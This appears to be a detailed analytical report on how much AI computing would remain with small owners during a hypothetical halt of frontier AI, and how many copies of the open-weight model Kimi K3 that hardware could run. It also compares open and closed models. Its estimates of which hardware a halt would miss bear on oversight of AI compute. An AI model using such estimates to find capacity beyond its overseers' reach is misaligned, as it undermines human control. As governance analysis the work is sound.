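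Universities tend to have older equipment. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks which chips researchers name in open AI papers. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, still leads with a projected 15,327 mentions in 2026, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and H200 combined. The RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, has 6,557. Mentions don't measure how many GPUs universities own, and many of the researchers rent theirs, but the figures still suggest that a typical university group would struggle to assemble a server big enough for Kimi K3.

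### The sites a halt would reach first

Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large AI data centers were running or under construction in July 2026. The article gives their combined capacity as about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed computing power. But 12 million is 27% of 44 million, far more than chipmakers had sold by then, so the 12 million probably includes capacity that nobody has built yet. If the 27% covers only what was running, these sites had about 8 million H100-equivalents in operation.

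Either way, well over half of the world's AI chips are in data centers too small or too little known to make the list. Hyperscalers own many of these chips too, so authorities could reach much more hardware by giving orders to a few owners than by visiting the 60 largest buildings.

Outside the hyperscalers, the biggest clusters are still easy to find. Air Street Press compiles a list from company statements, supercomputer rankings and news reports. These are some of the clusters that were running on July 1, 2026:

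| Cluster | Type of owner | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (xAI) | AI developer | 200,000 H100-generation |
| Cortex (Tesla) | car company | about 66,000 H100-equivalents |
| CoreWeave | neocloud | 42,000 H200 |
| Voltage Park | neocloud | 24,000 H100-generation |
| JUPITER (Germany) | national supercomputer | 23,536 GH200 |
| Bruno (Mistral, France) | AI developer | 13,800 GB300 |
| Industrial AI Cloud (Deutsche Telekom) | telecom company | 10,000 B200 or B300 |
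| Naver Cloud (South Korea) | internet company | 4,000 B200 or B300 |
| E2E Networks (India) | cloud company | 1,024 B200 or B300 |

The running Nvidia clusters on Air Street Press' list total about 620,000 GPUs, or roughly 0.8 million H100-equivalents. That is less than a tenth of the roughly 9 million outside the hyperscalers, even before removing the few listed clusters that hyperscalers own. An inspector with only public sources would therefore miss most of the hardware, although sales records from Nvidia and the server makers would show much more.

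Announced projects total far more GPUs than running ones. For the GB200 and GB300, the index lists 100,128 GPUs in operation, 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million that companies or governments have only announced. HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia plans up to 600,000 GB300s, and South Korea has a national program for 260,000 GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. If these projects go ahead, much more capacity will lie outside the hyperscalers, but it will be at large sites with government backing.

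### Chips that one company owns and another uses

Ownership figures don't show who would lose access in a halt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, including CoreWeave. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably over 1 million. Almost all of this capacity is listed under other companies in the ownership data.

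Companies that a halt would stop already use some of the hardware outside the hyperscalers. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Meta rents from CoreWeave. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and offers it to its own customers. Nscale, a British neocloud, has promised Microsoft 200,000 GB300s. Once installed, these would count as about 500,000 H100-equivalents held by a neocloud, even though a hyperscaler would be using them.

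There are no public totals for such leases, so the 2–4 million with small owners can't be divided into leased and free capacity.

Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Hyperscalers own much of the rest, which they use to recommend videos and choose ads, or rent to thousands of smaller customers. If a halt switched off the hyperscalers, someone who now runs an open-weight model on Amazon's GPUs would lose access and might try to move to a neocloud. Small owners could then face far more demand than they do today.

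### The small cloud companies

Estimates of the number of GPU clouds run from about 145 to over 200. Ben Baldieri, who writes an industry newsletter, gave the lower figure to the trade publication DCD in 2025. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 providers in November 2025, up from 124 in October 2024 and 169 in March 2025. Structure Research's *Market Share Report* covers only 38 neocloud and state-backed operators, and matches owners with users to avoid counting capacity twice.

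Fewer than 209 companies own a meaningful amount of hardware. Nanos and colleagues' list also includes hyperscalers, marketplaces and state-backed projects. Baldieri describes a few well-funded companies with their own data centers or large leases, and a middle group with fewer facilities. Below them are many resellers and brokers, who sell the same capacity "over and over again", so adding up what every provider advertises would count some GPUs several times.

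Capacity is also very concentrated. Nanos and colleagues rated 84 of the 209 providers, which they say cover 95% of the market by volume, so the other 125 share about 5%. If that market includes every AI chip in the world, those 125 had about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 8,000 each on average. If only a quarter of all chips were for rent, they had 250,000, or 2,000 each. Many are probably much smaller, since a few larger ones would pull up the average. The head of a company that sells software to GPU clouds told DCD that starting one costs at least half a million dollars, which buys one or two eight-GPU servers at $30,000–40,000 per GPU.

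#### What they rent out

Small providers mostly rent out the eight-GPU servers typical of neoclouds. Nanos and colleagues expect a provider to offer at least H100s, and mark down providers with nothing newer than A100s or RTX 3090 gaming cards. At the time of their tests, the better providers also had H200s and B200s, or AMD's equivalents. They expect groups of servers to be connected by InfiniBand or similarly fast Ethernet.

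Not every provider can deliver a working cluster. Some first installed Slurm, a standard program for sharing a cluster among users, only about a week before Nanos and colleagues tested their clusters. Others were still trying to get their fast networks to work with common software. A single server avoids most of these problems, so more providers may be able to run K3 on one eight-B300 server than to reliably link several older servers.

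Internet connections are less of an obstacle. In a test download of a small model, the median provider reached about 3.4 gigabits per second, and the fastest exceeded 6. At the median speed, K3's 1.56 TB would take about an hour to download.

### Marketplaces and token-paid networks

Vast.ai, RunPod, io.net and Akash are marketplaces, though some also offer capacity from data centers they work with. Their advertised totals are a poor guide to how many GPUs a customer could use. The same card may appear on two platforms, or its owner may have switched it off. A neocloud may also list spare servers that are already counted in its own fleet. In 2024, io.net found that people had registered large numbers of GPUs that didn't exist.

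Some networks record rentals on a public ledger, which can show how many machines have a paying customer. This gives a minimum count of a network's machines, but the ledger can't confirm that an idle machine exists or has the memory its owner claims.

Independent counts are scarce. Own Your Mind (2026), a newsletter, scored 14 GPU networks by who runs the machines and whether anyone can join. A network with a high score would survive the loss of any single company, which matters in a halt, but the score doesn't measure how many GPUs the network has. TXID News' *Akash Network Pitches the Homenode Thesis, Betting Personal GPUs Will Power AI* (2026) describes Akash's hope that people will run GPUs at home and sell the time they don't need. This is a plan for future supply, not a count of the GPUs available now.

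As a guess, these platforms together may have 20,000 to 200,000 working GPUs, or 10,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents, since many are gaming cards. Even the high end is small compared with the 2–4 million with small owners, and most of it isn't additional, because the data-center servers belong to neoclouds and other firms and many of the gaming cards are in people's homes. Marketplaces are more useful for finding hardware quickly than as an extra supply.

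Users told Nanos and colleagues that drivers, hardware and internet connections fail so often on certain marketplaces that renting a single machine there is like playing Russian roulette.

### Home machines

Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI accelerators, so the 31 million excludes gaming PCs. Manufacturers ship roughly 30–40 million desktop graphics cards a year, and Steam, the largest store for PC games, has well over 100 million monthly users. Roughly 100–200 million PCs therefore have a graphics card that could run at least a small model.

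The shares here are rounded and come from Steam's regular survey of its users' hardware. They date from about 2025, so cards with more memory are probably somewhat more common now.

| Graphics memory | Rough share of PCs | Number of PCs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB or less | 60% | 60–120 million |
| 10–12 GB | 25% | 25–50 million |
| 16–20 GB | 12% | 12–24 million |
| 24 GB or more | 2–3% | 2–6 million |

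The survey is voluntary and covers only Steam users, so it misses office workstations and most Macs. Some of those machines have far more memory than a gaming card, but they are much rarer than gaming PCs.

Only the cards in the bottom row are of much use for a frontier-scale model, because a card with 16 GB or less can't hold even one 17 GB layer of K3 without further compression. In peak 8-bit operations, an RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's throughput, an RTX 5090 about 0.4, and an older RTX 3090 about 0.15. The 2–6 million cards with enough memory therefore add up to roughly 0.5–2 million H100-equivalents.

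Few of these cards would be available at any one time. Most owners use their PCs for something else, turn them off at night and have never heard of swarm software. If one owner in a hundred joined, they would contribute 20,000–60,000 cards.

#### Do home PCs out-compute Anthropic?

In June 2026, the technology writer Brian Roemmele claimed that the world's home PCs together have more computing power than Anthropic. He is probably right if computing power is measured in operations per second. A typical gaming card is equivalent to about 0.05–0.1 H100s, so 100–200 million of them equal 5–20 million H100s. Anthropic had the equivalent of a little over 1 million at the end of 2025. If it was on course to quadruple that in a year, as Epoch AI's forecasts suggest, it had about 2 million by June.

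The comparison adds up the arithmetic each chip could do alone and doesn't account for whether the chips can work together on one model. About 97% of the home PCs have too little memory for a frontier-scale model's layers, and the rest have to exchange data over home internet connections. For example, 56 RTX 5090s, just enough to hold K3, count as about 24 H100s, while a server with eight B300s counts as 20. But the 5090s, working as a swarm, would produce only a few percent as much text as the server.

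Anthropic's chips sit in data centers with fast links and run all day. It would be fairer to claim only that home PCs have a lot of computing power for jobs that fit on one card, such as running small models. Anthropic's chips can also do those jobs, and many that home PCs can't.

### The tiers side by side

This table updates the estimates to mid-2026, which is close to what should be running in December. It scales the estimates for Chinese and small owners by the growth of the world total, from 20 to 31 million. For CoreWeave and xAI, the lower figures are roughly what they had at the end of 2025, and the higher ones come from their expansion plans. Two rows overlap with others, so the columns can't be summed to get a total.

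| Tier | Low (million H100-equivalents) | High (million H100-equivalents) | Typical memory per machine | Typical links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI and Tesla | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.6–2.3 TB per server, 14–21 TB per rack | NVLink within a machine, fast cluster network between machines |
| CoreWeave | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6–2.3 TB per server, 14–21 TB per rack | the same |
| Chinese owners | 2.6 | 4.7 | 0.5–1.1 TB per server | NVLink or Huawei's own links, cluster network |
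| Other neoclouds, firms, universities and state projects | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.3–2.3 TB per server | NVLink within most servers; cluster network at the better sites, office Ethernet at others |
| The roughly 125 smallest GPU clouds (mostly part of the row above) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6–1.5 TB per server | NVLink within a server, uneven quality between servers |
| Marketplaces and token-paid networks (overlap with other rows) | 0.01 | 0.15 | 24 GB to 1.1 TB | PCIe or NVLink within a machine, internet between machines |
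| Home PCs with 24 GB or more | 0.5 | 2 | 24–32 GB | home internet, 20–500 Mbps |
| All other gaming PCs | 4.5 | 18 | 4–20 GB | home internet, 20–500 Mbps |

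## How many copies could that hardware run?

The small owners' data-center chips could probably run about 20,000 copies of Kimi K3 at once, enough for roughly 300,000 AI agents working at a normal speed. The number of copies could be as low as 2,500 if every assumption is pessimistic, or as high as 96,000 if every one is optimistic. Home GPUs and machines that run K3 from ordinary memory would add only about 1% to total output.

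### The sum for Kimi K3

Each copy is one instance of the model.

copies = H100-equivalents × share still available × share in suitable servers ÷ H100-equivalents per copy

agents = copies × output per copy ÷ output per agent

A server with eight B300s holds one copy and counts as 20 H100-equivalents, so one million H100-equivalents in such servers would run 50,000 copies. The small owners have two to four million H100-equivalents, but much of this hardware is older or serves customers that a halt would stop.

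| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents with small owners | 2 million | 3 million | 4 million |
| Share still running and free to use | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of that in servers suited to K3 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| H100-equivalents that can run K3 | 100,000 | 600,000 | 1.9 million |
| H100-equivalents per copy | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Copies | 2,500 | 20,000 | 96,000 |
| Output per copy (tokens/s) | 400 | 500 | 900 |
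| Total output (tokens/s) | 1 million | 10 million | 86 million |
| Agents using 30 tokens/s each | 33,000 | 330,000 | 2.9 million |

The share of this hardware that would still be available during a halt is a guess. State-backed projects may own a large part of it, and their governments could switch it off. Hyperscalers and AI developers rent an unknown part of the rest. The low case assumes that most of the capacity in both groups stops, and the high case assumes that nearly all of it keeps running.

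The evidence for the share in suitable servers is slightly better. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates from Nvidia's sales that OpenAI had about 1.5 Hopper GPUs (H100s and H200s) for each newer Blackwell GPU at the end of 2025. Each Blackwell GPU is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so Blackwell GPUs provide about 63% of the computing power in that mix. The middle case uses a lower share, 40%, because small owners probably have older chips on average, and some have only a single eight-B200 server, which can't hold K3. This share excludes Hopper servers, which can hold K3 but currently run it very badly.

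A copy running on two eight-B200 servers uses about 40 H100-equivalents. The middle case assumes equal numbers of copies on these pairs and on single B300 servers.

#### Output per server and per agent

The output figures come mainly from Umans, which tested K3 with 8,192-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, clearing the cache before every round. One eight-B300 server produced 552 output tokens per second for 16 simultaneous requests, and just over 900 under heavier load. Two eight-B200 servers leveled off at 400–430 tokens per second. Applying the efficiency losses that Epoch AI found for an earlier Kimi model gives an estimate of about 540 tokens per second for the B300 server with 16 users, close to Umans's measurement.

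An agent generates text only part of the time. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test that replays 393 real coding sessions. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, followed by a 3.8-second pause while the agent runs a tool. At 50 tokens per second, the output takes about 9 seconds to generate. Including the pause and a one-second wait for the first token, the agent averages about 32 output tokens per second.

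The same test gives a more direct count of agents. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B200 vs B300* lists about 10 simultaneous sessions on B300s and 19 on B200s, each at 53 tokens per second. It doesn't give the number of chips, but eight B300s and 16 B200s would fit, because total traffic per session would then be nearly the same on both. If those chip counts are right, the middle case's 20,000 copies could serve about 290,000 agents, compared with 330,000 based on Umans' figures. A session can also launch several sub-agents, so counting those would make the number somewhat higher.

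The low and high cases would occur only if every assumption were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the plausible range is about a factor of three either way, which gives 100,000 to 1 million agents.

### Home GPUs and ordinary memory

Roughly 4 million home PCs have a large enough graphics card. If 1% of them joined in, their 40,000 cards would form about 430 swarms, each with one card per layer of K3. Each swarm would produce 50–100 tokens per second, for a combined total of about 32,000 tokens per second at the middle of that range.

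Dividing that by 30 tokens per second would suggest about 1,100 agents, but the network delay alone limits each request to about a third of a token per second. Even if all 4 million cards joined, they would produce about a third as much in total as the small owners' servers, and each user's request would run no faster.

Nobody seems to count the servers with enough ordinary memory for offloading, which is 1.5 TB or more. Manufacturers ship over ten million servers a year. If one in a thousand from the past five years had enough memory and was free, about 50,000 would be available, and at two tokens per second each they would produce 100,000 tokens per second in total. Smaller trillion-parameter models could run on more machines. In an anonymous benchmark, *1T MoE Kimi-K2.5 CPU Inference*, one fits into 768 GB of ordinary memory and runs without a GPU.

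| Source of computing, middle case | Copies of K3 | Output (tokens/s) | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoclouds below CoreWeave, firms, universities, state projects | 14,700 | 7.3 million | 72% |
| The roughly 125 smallest GPU clouds | 5,300 | 2.7 million | 26% |
| Offloading machines | 50,000 | 0.1 million | 1% |
| Home GPUs in swarms | 430 | 0.03 million | 0.3% |

The split between the two server rows assumes that the smallest clouds have 0.8 million of the 3 million H100-equivalents. Marketplaces have no separate row because most of their servers belong to owners already in the table.

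Offloading machines would run 50,000 copies, more than all the servers combined, but produce 1% of the text, so a count of copies alone is misleading. These copies would suit people who each want private access to K3 and can wait hours for an answer.

CoreWeave and the Chinese owners would affect the total far more than home users would. If 80% of CoreWeave's chips and 40% of China's could run K3 as efficiently as in the middle case, they would add about 80,000 copies, four times as many as the small owners could run. The estimate may be too high for China, because many of the chips there are Huawei's or weakened Nvidia models.

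### Smaller models

DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, can stand in for models of about 300 billion parameters, and the dense Qwen3.8 27B can stand in for models of about 30 billion. Their weights take up about 160 GB and 15 GB respectively, so they fit on far more of the small owners' chips than larger models do.

Epoch AI's figures for efficiency losses give a rough speed for each model. If every step reads all of V4 Flash's weights, eight H100s take about 25 milliseconds per step and serve 32 users at 40 tokens per second each, or about 1,300 tokens per second in total. One H100 running the Qwen model would reach 1,600 tokens per second, but processing new 8,000-token prompts would take about half its time, reducing that to 800. The Qwen model is a tenth of V4 Flash's size but needs about twice as much arithmetic per token because it is dense.

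| Model | H100-equivalents per copy | Share of available chips suited to it | Copies (low / middle / high) | Agents (low / middle / high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 20–40 | 20–60% | 2,500 / 20,000 / 96,000 | 33,000 / 330,000 / 2.9 million |
| About 300 billion parameters | 8 | 80% | 50,000 / 150,000 / 320,000 | 2.2 / 6.5 / 14 million |
| About 30 billion parameters | 1 | 95% | 480,000 / 1.4 million / 3 million | 13 / 38 / 81 million |

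For the smaller models, only the number of available chips changes between the cases. The middle estimate for the 300-billion-parameter model works out to about five agents per H100-equivalent. Quilici and colleagues show a test of a somewhat larger model, MiniMax M3, in which four B200s handled 40 sessions, or about four sessions per H100-equivalent. The estimate for the 30-billion-parameter model is probably too high, because long agent conversations could fill an 80 GB card before it reached 32 users.

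In the middle case, a model a tenth the size of K3 allows about 20 times as many agents, because twice as many of the available chips can run it and each H100-equivalent produces about ten times as much text.

### Compared with the leading developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
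|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The total is about 6.1 million. If it grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, it reached about 9.5 million by mid-2026, the date of the small owners' figures. The mid-2026 total may well be higher, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts annual growth in computing spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

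In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between serving users and research. If all five did the same, about 4.7 million H100-equivalents were serving users by mid-2026. The small owners' chips that could run K3 equal 13% of that number in the middle case, 2% in the low case and 40% in the high case.

The surviving share of service would probably be smaller than the surviving share of computing, because the developers have better hardware. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, each GPU in a GB300 rack handles 11,814 tokens per second when each user gets 107 tokens per second. A B300 outside such a rack handles about 4,000 at a similar speed per user. If all the developers' chips performed as well as those racks, 13% of the computing would provide only about 4% of the output.

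This comparison also assumes that the developers' own models need about as much hardware to run as K3. Quilici and colleagues put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models in the same size range as K3, but Anthropic hasn't published their sizes.

Even a small share could serve many people. The 600,000 H100-equivalents in the middle case are about two-thirds of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025 to serve around a billion users. But most of those users ask short questions, which take far less computing than a coding agent that runs all day.

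### What changes the answer most

Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others at their middle values, which give 10 million tokens per second.

| Assumption | Range | Total output (million tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents with small owners | 2–4 million | 7–13 |
| Share still running and free to use | 25–80% | 5–16 |
| Share in servers suited to K3 | 20–60% | 5–15 |
| Output per H100-equivalent | 10–45 tokens/s | 6–27 |
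| Use of H200 servers | none, or half of the older chips | 10–27 |

The last row depends on software that nobody had written by August 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B300 vs H200* lists 70 tokens per second for an H200 and 5,944 for a B300, with the H200 system serving a single session. The H200 figure is the same at all three speeds compared, so it probably comes from one test. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes the H200's poor result mainly to a lack of engineering work, because Hopper chips like the H200 need their own low-level programs for K3.

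With good software, memory bandwidth would allow two H200 servers to produce a total of about 600 tokens per second for 32 users. If half of the older chips left out of the middle case are H200s, those H200s could run another 28,000 copies and add 17 million tokens per second. A halt would give their owners a strong reason to get that software written. They might use K3 to help, since its model card lists this kind of programming among its strengths.

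The number of agents also depends on how fast each one has to run. Based on SemiAnalysis' session counts, the hardware in the middle case could run about 290,000 agents at 53 tokens per second each, 140,000 at 98, or 70,000 at 142.

Longer prompts also reduce output. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. K3 should slow down less, because most of its layers store a fixed amount of data regardless of prompt length. An operator who can't cache earlier text would still serve far fewer agents than these estimates imply.

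### Demand, skill and repairs

#### Competing demand

The small owners already have customers for their GPUs, and a halt would bring many more. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees use about 1 million output tokens each per day. At that rate, the GPUs in the middle case would supply about 860,000 people, or 6% of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily.

Rental prices would therefore rise, perhaps steeply, which would push out casual users long before it stopped a determined one. If the price of an eight-B300 server rose tenfold, to $200–240 an hour, many companies and some criminal groups could still afford it. Competing demand therefore limits the total number of agents available for any one purpose much more than it limits access to a single copy.

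#### Skill

Getting K3 to run takes an experienced engineer rather than a large laboratory. Umans got it running without early access on the day Moonshot AI published the weights. It used the public download and open-source programs, including LMSYS' SGLang, that supported the model from that day. Lambda publishes setup files for two B200 servers, and users mainly have to adapt those files to their own storage and network.

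Getting good performance is harder. Umans' first setup on two B200 servers could safely handle only two agents, and it stopped making progress when the company tried four or eight. SemiAnalysis probably used the same number of chips for its 19 sessions. On its single B300 server, Umans cut the longest pause in an answer from about 22 seconds to 1.26 seconds by changing how prompts and answers shared the GPUs. An owner who installs the software without tuning it could therefore get a fraction of the output assumed in the middle case, at least until someone shares better settings.

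#### Failures and spare parts

Long runs also expose faults that short tests miss. Quilici and colleagues describe a bug in LMCache, a program that stores KV caches outside GPU memory. During sustained K3 runs, the bug led to corrupted text and eventually crashed the GPUs. Engineers at Nvidia, AMD and other companies write many of the fixes for such problems, and a halt might stop them from contributing.

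Hardware failures would reduce the number of copies more gradually. If 5% of GPUs failed each year and Nvidia stopped supplying replacements, about a third of eight-GPU servers would lose at least one GPU in the first year. Seven B300s have enough memory for K3, but the usual way of dividing the model needs eight, so owners would have to change the software or take working GPUs from other broken servers. If they could swap parts freely, they would keep about 95% of their copies after a year, compared with about 66% if every damaged server stayed out of use.

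## Would only smaller or older models be left?

Owners of a suitable server would still have a model close to the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, scores about as well as the best public closed model did three months ago, and its files are the same size as K3's. Someone with one gaming card would have to use a model about a hundredth of that size. The best models of that size are roughly ten months behind on benchmarks, and probably further behind in real work.

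### K3 and the closed models of July 2026

K3's model card, on Dell's catalog page, gives its scores beside those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Kind of task | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | command-line work | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| BrowseComp | finding facts on the web | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
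| FrontierSWE | software engineering | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | expert questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | expert questions | 56.0 | 63.0 | 58.0 |
| CritPt | physics research problems | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a desktop computer | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | professional work | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 |

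K3 does best at programming and multi-step agent tasks. On the coding and agent tests for which the card gives both models' scores, K3 beat Sol on 23 of 30 and Fable 5 on 11 of 29. It is weaker on very hard questions, although it trails Sol by only one or two points on Humanity's Last Exam. K3 trails Fable 5 by 61 points on GDPval-AA, which means that judges comparing the two models' work should prefer Fable 5's about 59% of the time.

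Moonshot AI ran many of these tests itself, often running K3 in its own agent software. Safety filters also contributed to some of K3's wins, because Anthropic's service sends certain Fable 5 requests to a fallback, apparently a weaker model. This happened on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs that K3 won by 42 to 35. The scores are a fair guide to what customers could buy in July, but they probably understate Fable 5's own ability.

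### What has come out since

Both sides have since released stronger models. Moonshot AI published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, and Amazon published those of Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, on December 1. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on an Artificial Analysis index that puts older and newer models on one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 368 points, ahead of K3.1 Pro (337) and Ergo (323). Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days before December 3, and Fable 5 reached Ergo's level 177 days before that same date.

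The three-month gap looks wider when measured in points. Fable 5 already scored at least 323 in June, so the frontier has risen by at most 45 points since then. K3.1 Pro trails the frontier by 31 points, which is at least two-thirds of that rise.

The gap is even wider on GDPx, a new SemiAnalysis test with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. The best model from any other developer, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%. Another Gemini model came sixth with 10.1%, so no open-weight model can have scored higher than that, which is about half of Astra's score. Safety filters lowered the scores of Astra and Fable 5.2 on this test too.

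### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI estimates that open models lagged the leading models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, it finds the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of those samples. This is a generous test, and the lag would be six months if the open model's central score had to be higher. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

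Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, using METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete half the time. Task length here means the time a human expert would need. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and their task length doubled every 5.5 months:

lag = log₂(1.74) × 5.5 months ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla's fit also has open models doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, which seems unlikely. The fit may rest on very few open models. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, says METR last tested a Chinese model in November 2025. That model, from the Kimi K2 series, was level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out more than eight months earlier.

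Hugging Face's Fall 2026 report puts open models two to five months behind closed ones, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *Open source*. The page's summary doesn't include a method, but the range is close to what Raschka finds for individual releases. He counts the days from the release of the first closed model with at least the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. The lag at release was 64 days for K3.1 Pro, 71 for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo. It then grows by a day every day until the next strong open model appears. K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days within a month.

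#### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers can train on tasks that resemble public benchmarks, or on leaked questions. *How far behind are open models?* tests for this by comparing nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private. For each benchmark, it sets score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long open models took to reach each one after a closed model first did. Open models lag by 4–6 months on the public benchmarks and 8–10 months on the private ones.

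The private figure could be somewhat too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI also had access to most problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests. Still, the analysis suggests the gap in real work is larger than either number, because closed developers have more customers to learn from and less need to optimize for benchmark scores.

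Tests of particular skills also give longer lags than four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, gives six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026 and about seven for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

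| Source | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, via AIAIAI.FYI | not given | 2–5 months |
| Raschka | composite index, December 2026 | 3 months (K3.1 Pro), 6 months (Ergo) |
| Epoch AI | composite index, early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter test |
| Mozilla | length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| AISI | cyber skills, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
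| Epoch AI | cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Users also notice a difference. K3 may outscore Fable 5 on the composite of agent benchmarks that Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) built in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around it.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models caught up with the first leading model of each era in about half the time they took in the era before. They took 8.5 months to catch up in the reasoning era and 4.8 in the agent era. AISI also measured a larger lag in 2025, of 6–10 months. But Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap has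 grown since January 2025. The studies disagree partly because a single strong release can change the result by months.

These lags cover only released models. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable 5's release. If Fable 5.1 had the same delay, K3.1 Pro would be about seven months behind what Anthropic had internally. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

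### What one gaming card can run

Small owners without a large server face a second lag, between frontier models and those that fit on one consumer GPU. Epoch AI estimated this lag at 6–12 months in August 2025 and has not published an update. For each of four benchmarks, it fitted one trend line to the leading models and another to the best open models that fit on one consumer GPU, then measured the average gap in months between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis' index, about 7.4 on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

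The estimate assumes four-bit weights and an 8,000-token conversation, which would let an RTX 4090 hold a model of about 27 billion parameters and an RTX 5090 one of about 40 billion. Reasoning models often write much more. Epoch AI calculates that a 20,000-token answer could need 15 gibibytes of cache instead of 6.6, which would reduce the limits to about 11 and 25 billion parameters. Some newer models use less cache, so the limits depend on the model's design.

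Results from 2026 fit the old estimate fairly well. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had passed that level in April 2025, about ten months earlier. Qwen's score was 12 points below the frontier at the time, while the best open models of any size were 8 points below it.

For newer models, Mozilla gives the gap in points rather than months. In September 2026, the best model that could run on one GPU scored 23 points below the top of Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that could run on one server scored 10 points below. K3 was only two points behind Fable 5, so Mozilla's "one server" is probably an older type that can't hold K3.

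Small models are also getting easier to run. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes two open models trained on the same data: a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 36 billion. The mixture of experts scores within a few points of the dense model on every benchmark while using a seventh as many parameters per token. At four bits per parameter, it takes up about 20 GB and reads about 3 GB per token. An ordinary PC with 32 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 80 GB/s could therefore run it without a GPU, at no more than about 30 tokens per second.

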